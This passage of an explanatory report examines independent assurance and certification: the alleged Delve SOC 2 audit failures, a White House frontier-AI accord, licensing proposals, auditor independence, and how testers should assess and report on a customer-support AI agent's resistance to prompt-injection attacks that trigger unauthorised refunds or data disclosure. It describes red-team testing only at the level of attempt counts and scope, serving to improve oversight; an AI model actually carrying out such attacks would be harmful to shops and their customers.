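The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The accountants in the article agree that the tools save work, because an auditor can pull evidence directly from a client's systems instead of collecting dozens of screenshots. The risk comes from combining the tools with referrals and promises of speed.

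### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, one of these software companies, of faking compliance. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleged that the company had in effect acted as the auditor by drafting tests and conclusions in advance, and that audit firms had rubber-stamped the results.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes the evidence from a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of clients' reports. A text analysis found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports had word-for-word identical auditor conclusions, with a word missing from the same sentence.

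Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company faked reports or evidence. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose an auditor from Delve's network or bring their own. It also says that Delve's pre-filled board minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit, and that reports overlap because companies adopt standard sets of controls.

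Standard controls explain some of the repetition, and auditors' opinions normally follow set wording. A shared template could even explain the missing word. The identical text suggests that nobody read the reports carefully, but it doesn't prove that nobody tested the controls. The more serious allegation is that someone wrote conclusions before the observation periods had ended, since nobody can honestly reach a Type 2 opinion before then.

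Delve's own account also describes customers editing a draft report and auditors "next" testing the controls. An early draft can contain harmless background, such as the description of the company, but if it already contains test results, the auditor has a strong incentive to confirm them.

In April, TechCrunch reported that Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, but Delve continued to deny fraud.

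AICPA is also investigating anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, according to a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page. The notice doesn't name the vendor. AICPA promises to act against members who broke professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms.

The case matters for continuous assurance because most of the formal safeguards were supposedly in place. The software company didn't sign the reports, the signatories were meant to be licensed accountants, and the customers could choose their auditor. If the allegations are true, the tests still weren't independent. A shop that received one of the reports could have discovered this only by comparing it with other companies' reports or asking the auditor for details of the tests.

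### The White House accord

The largest AI developers have now promised to hire outside assessors themselves. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

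1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these teams and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

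The accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an external auditor or what "independent" means, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a critical gap: two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and outside review of assessors' work.

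Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, including AIUC-1 audits. Strict qualification rules would probably bring Schellman clients and keep out some competitors. Her criticism is still sound, because "independent external auditor or evaluator" could describe almost any outside firm. Her financial interest matters more in judging the remedy. If the rules favoured accreditation and audit experience, they might exclude small research groups that are better at attacking models. Desai herself writes that assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals.

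There is still a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary accord. The companies can start as soon as they hire assessors, whereas the EU needed more than five years to launch its first cybersecurity certification scheme. Nobody yet knows which qualifications predict good assessments of frontier models, so a law written today might require the wrong ones for years. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open whether its measures will become law.

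This case depends on the companies publishing enough for outsiders to learn from the first round. If they keep the reports, the scopes and the assessors' contracts private, lawmakers will know little more in a year than they do now. The companies would also be writing the standards for their own assessors, which is a conflict of interest.

### Licences and a profession

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a June discussion draft by two members of the US Congress, would go much further. The director of a federal AI standards centre would license "independent verification organizations". Each applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry, report its sources of funding and submit its testing methods for approval.

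Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier every six months. The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any important limits on that access. If the verifier determined that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the director, and the developer would have another seven days to respond.

These provisions are closer to continuous assurance than anything in the accord, but the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The draft also requires the director to revoke a verifier's licence on finding that models it verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. This discourages careless approvals, but it might also make a verifier hesitate to report its own mistakes. Treating prompt self-reporting more leniently would help.

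The draft covers developers with revenue above $500 million and risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so it wouldn't directly protect the shops. The support agent's supplier might need a verifier, but its vendor wouldn't.

The UK chose to build up the market first. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though third-party firms were a relatively small part of it. The government planned to bring together a consortium to lay the foundations of an assurance profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Such a code would give assessors a reason to refuse bad contracts, but wouldn't stop a vendor from hiring someone who hadn't signed it. The government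 website now labels the roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so assessors should check whether the plan is still policy before relying on it.

### Random assignment, insurers and audits of auditors

The measures so far leave the choice of assessor to the client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested removing that choice. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

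The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't be attributed to random assignment alone. People who can attack a language model are also harder to find than people who can measure smoke from a chimney. A scheme for AI could draw assessors at random from a short list of firms with the right skills. The vendor would need the right to object to a firm, but only for stated reasons, such as the firm also working for a competitor.

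Insurers that certify agents, as AIUC does, also have a financial reason to be accurate. A good precedent is from the 1890s, when American insurers helped fund what became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire risk.

Insurers could learn from a long record of fires, but they have much less experience with losses caused by AI agents. Their incentive to prevent losses also ends at the policy's limit. In the worst case described earlier, attackers could take up to $500,000 in a month, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $100,000 a year for unauthorised refunds would lose only $100,000. A customer whose address leaks may suffer harm that the policy doesn't cover. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding prompt injection from the policy, which doesn't make the shops any safer. Insurance is therefore a useful addition to independent tests if the shops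 can see the limits and exclusions.

Assessors' own work can also be checked. US accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of their work, generally every three years. After reviewing concerns about high-volume SOC 2 work, the AICPA told reviewers in May 2026 that examining a single engagement is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy reports that when the risk looks high, reviewers may now select about five engagements from different partners and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or test procedures suggest that the firm didn't adapt its work to each client.

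AICPA peer review would probably catch the kind of copying alleged in the Delve case, but only after many customers had relied on the reports. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. The firm under review also generally chooses and pays its reviewer. The AICPA partly makes up for this by having specialists recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

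For AI tests, a second laboratory could repeat one test in ten, chosen at random after the first laboratory has submitted its results. If the first laboratory had passed 20 agents without testing them, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them would be retested. The second laboratory wouldn't get exactly the same numbers, because the agent's behaviour varies, but it could ask for the original logs and find that there were none.

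### People outside the contract

All these arrangements mainly serve companies and the buyers of their products. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

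An independent assessor can't fix a scope like that. For the support agent, the vendor and the shops may both be unwilling to pay for tests of every way the agent could disclose a customer's messages, since the customer bears much of the harm. Customers should therefore be able to report incidents directly to the assessor, and a consumer group should be able to comment on the scope before it becomes final.

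### Choosing the support agent's assessor

The vendor needs an accounting firm for its SOC 2 report and a separate team of testers with experience attacking AI agents. It should hire a certification body and let that body choose and pay the testers, so that they don't depend directly on the vendor. With a fixed three-year fee, paid a year in advance, the testers would have less to lose by reporting a failure. The vendor should be able to dismiss them only for stated reasons, and any dismissal should appear on the certificate's web page.

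This still leaves the vendor paying for everything indirectly. The shops could pay instead, but if they hired the testers themselves, the work would count as second-party assessment under ISO/IEC's definitions. A better compromise is to give the shops a vote on the choice of certification body and on any decision to replace it.

Before signing, the vendor and the shops can use the following checklist, which includes several questions that IANS and the Journal of Accountancy recommend:

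| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the accreditation or licence cover this work? | A current list that includes the relevant kind of test | "Accredited", with no scope |
| Who will attack the agent? | Named people with results from similar agents | Staff who have only audited procedures |
| Who designed the tests? | The assessor, using some attacks the vendor hasn't seen | The vendor or the company that supplies its compliance software |
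| When does the assessor write the conclusions? | After the tests or the observation period | A draft that already contains results |
| What else connects the assessor to the vendor or its software supplier? | A written list of fees, referrals and investments | Referral income that the assessor won't disclose |
| How much of the assessor's income comes from this vendor? | Under 15%, or a disclosed figure with extra outside review | The assessor couldn't afford to lose the contract |
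| How many assessments does each examiner complete? | Few enough to allow weeks of work on each | Hundreds a year, or a promise of results within days |
| Who can stop publication? | Nobody, apart from a short delay while the vendor blocks an attack | The vendor approves the final report |
| Has anyone checked the assessor's own work? | A recent outside review, with its findings | A new firm that nobody has reviewed |
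| When did the assessor last fail or suspend a client? | An example, with names removed if necessary | Never, after many assessments |

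## Reporting the result and checking whether certificates predict security

Most shops will rely on a short statement or a badge on the vendor's website to decide whether the support agent may read their customers' orders and issue refunds. They will never see the assessor's test logs, so the statement needs enough detail for a shop to tell what the assessor examined, how and when.

### What the report must state

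Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a study of how product evaluations fail, notes that a product can get a Common Criteria certificate even though nobody examined its most-used features. Patel used to evaluate products at an accredited laboratory. To keep readers from overlooking such gaps, a report on an AI system should state at least the following:

| Item | Why a shop needs it |
|---|---|
| Object, version and settings | The result may not hold for the next release, or with the input filter off |
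| Standard and edition | Requirements and attack lists change, sometimes within months |
| Access the assessor had | Without the training data, for example, the assessor can't say much about poisoning |
| Tests, with attempts and successes | The shop can calculate the upper confidence bound itself |
| Exceptions and untested parts | The shop can switch off functions that nobody tested |
| Date of the latest evidence | The report may come out months after the tests |
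| When the conclusion lapses | The shop knows when to look for a newer report |

The assessor should also record why each attack failed. In one of Patel's examples, an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection and the device closes the connection. The recording shows that the device refused the connection, but not whether the wrong password was the reason. An attack on the support agent could likewise fail because the filter blocked it, because the model refused, or because the test account had expired, in which case the failure is not evidence of security.

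*Who Assures the Verifier?* (2026), a study of the European Digital Identity Wallet, found that none of the sources it reviewed defined a standard record linking exact software and policy versions to a replayable input and a coded reason for the outcome. The support agent's assessor could keep such a record for every attempt and publish the number of attempts recorded under each reason.

### A misleading statement and a better one

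The vendor might like to publish this:

> Our AI agent is independently certified as secure. Experts tested it with more than 10,000 attacks, and our company has a SOC 2 report.

A shop can't tell from this how many attacks succeeded, which version the experts attacked or whether the refund tool was on. The SOC 2 report may be genuine, but it probably contains no attack tests. A better statement would be:

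> The assessor tested release 41 of the support agent against AIUC-1 (July 2026 requirements) and the vendor's limit of fewer than one successful attack in 1,000 attempts. The agent met both, using the supplier's model dated 3 September 2026, with the input filter on and refunds of up to $200 allowed. Of 10,510 attempts using 30 known types of attack, 3 led to an unauthorised refund or disclosure. The upper confidence bound on the success rate for these types is 0.074%. Other types may succeed more often. The assessor had the vendor's code, prompts and logs, but not the model's weights or training data, and reaches no conclusion about trojans or poisoning. It did not test voice calls or tools that shops connect themselves. It recorded one exception, which is that six hours of refund records are missing for 4 October. The latest evidence dates from 20 November 2026. This conclusion lapses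 on 20 February 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model, adds a tool or raises the refund limit without the assessor's approval. The certificate's web page lists the later releases that the assessor has approved.

### How much detail to publish

Detailed reports can help criminals as well as researchers find ways to attack a product. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study from Masaryk University in Czechia, describes how researchers broke the chip in Google's Titan security key. Attacking the chip directly was hard, so they used public certification reports to find smartcards with similar chips that were easier to experiment on.

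Too little detail can also leave users exposed. In June 2017, EU governments received a memo about a flaw that let attackers work out some secret keys. It named two affected products, but Estonia's national identity cards used a different chip with the same faulty software library. Estonia's government did not learn that its cards were affected until September, shortly before an election in which people could vote with them. A clear public list of the components in each certified product would have made the connection easier to find.

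Common Criteria laboratories keep their detailed technical reports confidential. Janovsky and colleagues want more openness, including repeatable tests and published reasons for dismissing a flaw. They looked at 25 updates to certified products that had known flaws. Several updates treated a flaw as outside the certificate's scope and left the explanation in a confidential document. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier.

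For the support agent, the assessor should publish the component versions, the types of attack, the counts and any exceptions the vendor has fixed. Attackers can already send the agent as many messages as it accepts, so hiding the counts would give little protection. The assessor should keep the wording of successful attacks secret, because attackers could reuse it. It can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack set, so that if there is a dispute later, an outside expert can check that the assessor hasn't changed the set.

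Vendors may object that details will leak to competitors. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study, found that vendors were fairly open with evaluators, or used other protections until trust developed. A shop with a security team could get a fuller report on similar terms.

### What buyers read into a certificate

A well-written report won't help a buyer who reads only the word "certified". A Common Criteria certificate means that a product met the criteria its vendor claimed, within a defined scope. But Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, says in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) that the word sounds as if someone had checked the product against every criterion that matters. Buyers also wrongly infer that a certified product has no vulnerabilities.

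Bakhtina suggests that a buyer first look up the exact version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and what is out of scope. This can take more than an hour for someone who doesn't know the scheme. The document won't show what researchers have found since it was issued, or whether the certificate is still active.

The assumptions behind a certificate are easy to miss. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything malicious to the local network. That certificate would offer little assurance to a buyer who lets guests use the office Wi-Fi.

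Buyers also treat a certificate for one part of a product as if it covered the whole product. FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, covers the module but not the application around it. A shop would make the same mistake if it treated a certificate for the supplier's hosting as evidence that the support agent is secure.

Sellers overrate certificates too. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish software companies, participants usually considered certification one of the most reliable ways to demonstrate security, but some pointed out that customers have to trust a certified company to keep following the practices it had when it got the certificate.

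### Known flaws in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University have the best data on what happens after certification. They collected records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to match the certified products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When they checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

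The researchers found at least one known flaw in 88 products with active certificates and 274 with archived ones, about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 13% of the certificates to any product in the database. The researchers left smartcards out of the detailed analysis because the smartcard industry seldom reports flaws to the database.

About 59% of the flaws became public after the product's certification date. Bakhtina quotes this as "6 in 10". It is a good reason to check for news about a certified product, but it doesn't show that the laboratories worked badly. If customers use a product for five years after certification and one year before it, most flaws will appear afterwards even if the evaluation was excellent. The other 41% weren't necessarily oversights either, since the vendor may have patched the certified version.

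The study also tested whether products with stricter evaluations have fewer or milder flaws. It used a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that a higher assurance level always goes with fewer or milder flaws. A product's overall assurance level had a correlation of −0.02 with its number of flaws, which could easily be chance, and −0.28 with their average severity. Products with stricter evaluations therefore tended to have milder flaws, but hardly fewer of them. This may partly reflect the kinds of product that seek higher levels.

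The main limitation is that the researchers didn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. They found that the most common types of flaw in certified products, such as buffer overflows, resemble those in open-source software, but the two groups could still differ in how many flaws they have.

*Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovský, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) examined how almost 6,000 certified products depend on each other. *sec-certs*, by two of the same researchers (Matyas and Svenda, 2026), reports that ten products are used in 16% of all active certified smartcards. A flaw in the cryptography of such widely used products would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on them. Customer-support agents could have the same problem if many vendors rent the same model, which is another reason to name the model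 in each report.

### Breaches and insurance claims

Studies of breaches would help a shop more than counts of flaws, but the evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 is limited. Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations using 40 major breaches. A sample of breaches can't give the breach rate among certified companies, because it omits the companies that had none. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) studied how share prices change when companies become certified, which measures what investors believe.

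The certifier PECB made a bolder claim in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. But only about 24,000 companies worldwide had the certificate in 2014, by PECB's own figures, so a short list of large breaches could easily include none of them even if certification made no difference to security.

The evidence for Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme for basic security measures, is better because it includes a comparison group. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. A minister later put the difference at 92% in a speech the UK government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

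But fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had the certificate in early 2024, as The Record reported, and careful firms are more likely to get one. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect at all. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of the others are, the claim rates will be:

- certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%
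- uncertified: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

Certified firms would make 79% fewer claims, almost exactly the reported difference. These numbers are deliberately extreme. The scheme's basic measures probably prevent some attacks, but the insurance comparison can't show how many.

If certified vendors have fewer breaches, the certificate is useful to a shop choosing between two vendors, which might not care whether certification made them safer or they were careful all along. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory does need to know, because careless firms that are forced to get a certificate may not become as safe as those that volunteered.

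### HITRUST's 99.62%

HITRUST's breach figure doesn't establish even the weaker claim. Its *2026 Trust Report* (2026) states that 99.62% of certified environments did not report a breach in 2025, up from 99.36% in 2022, and contrasts this with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had experienced one.

The two sets of numbers measure different things. HITRUST counts breaches inside the certified environment, which may be one product or data centre, while the surveys cover whole companies. The 43% figure HITRUST cites from a UK survey counts any "breach or attack". Another survey counts companies that have experienced a breach, apparently without a time limit.

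HITRUST contractually requires certified companies to report breaches, has assessors ask about them one year into the two-year certification, and searches public sources. But companies can't report breaches they haven't noticed, and public sources are incomplete. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 36 US states require companies to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 make the reports public.

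HITRUST also checked the 50 largest of 710 US health-care breaches published in 2025 and found none in a certified environment. This could happen even if certification did nothing. If 2% of the organisations at risk were certified, the chance of finding none would be 36%.

HITRUST deserves credit for collecting these data every year. It could make them much more informative by applying the same definition and searches to companies that applied for certification but didn't finish.

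### Testing whether AI certificates work

No AI-specific scheme appears to have published even an uncontrolled breach rate. HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* uses the company's general 99.62% figure to promote its AI certification, which companies can also get without a general assessment. The only AI-specific figure is "threat coverage" of over 97%, which is the share of attack techniques the requirements address, not how often attacks succeed.

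A better study would recruit vendors that sell customer-support agents and have applied for the same certificate, such as AIUC-1. It would randomly assign half to start certification immediately and the rest to wait a year. Because every vendor wanted the certificate and the groups were assigned at random, careful firms should be spread evenly between them.

The obvious outcome is whether an agent has a confirmed unauthorised refund or disclosure within 12 months. The number of agents needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

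n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of uncertified and certified agents that have an incident. If certification halves the risk, the study needs:

| Uncertified agents with an incident | Certified agents with an incident | Agents in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 0.76% | 0.38% (HITRUST's 2025 rate) | 6,200 |

If incidents are rare, it will take years before there are enough agents to compare incident rates. The main outcome should therefore be the attack success rate, measured at the start and after 12 months by a laboratory that doesn't know which agents are certified. If success rates typically vary between agents by a factor of about 2.7 (a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm), about 33 agents in each group would be enough to detect a halving of the rate, and 50 would allow for dropouts. The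 laboratory should use harder attacks than the certification test does, so that even good agents fail often enough to measure the rate.

Some vendors in the waiting group will fix weaknesses early to prepare for their own assessment, so the study may underestimate the benefit. A better test score doesn't guarantee smaller losses, so the researchers should also count incidents in both groups, using payment records and customers' complaints.

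Public breach databases would help only with disclosures, since notification laws don't cover fraudulent refunds. They are also slow. The final notification came 20 months after the attack on Change Healthcare, a US health-care payments company, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026). The researchers should keep collecting reports for at least a year after the 12 months end.

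AIUC would be a natural partner because it has the applicants and, for the agents it insures, the claims. Someone else should run the study and publish the plan in advance, because AIUC would lose business if the certificate turned out to make no difference.
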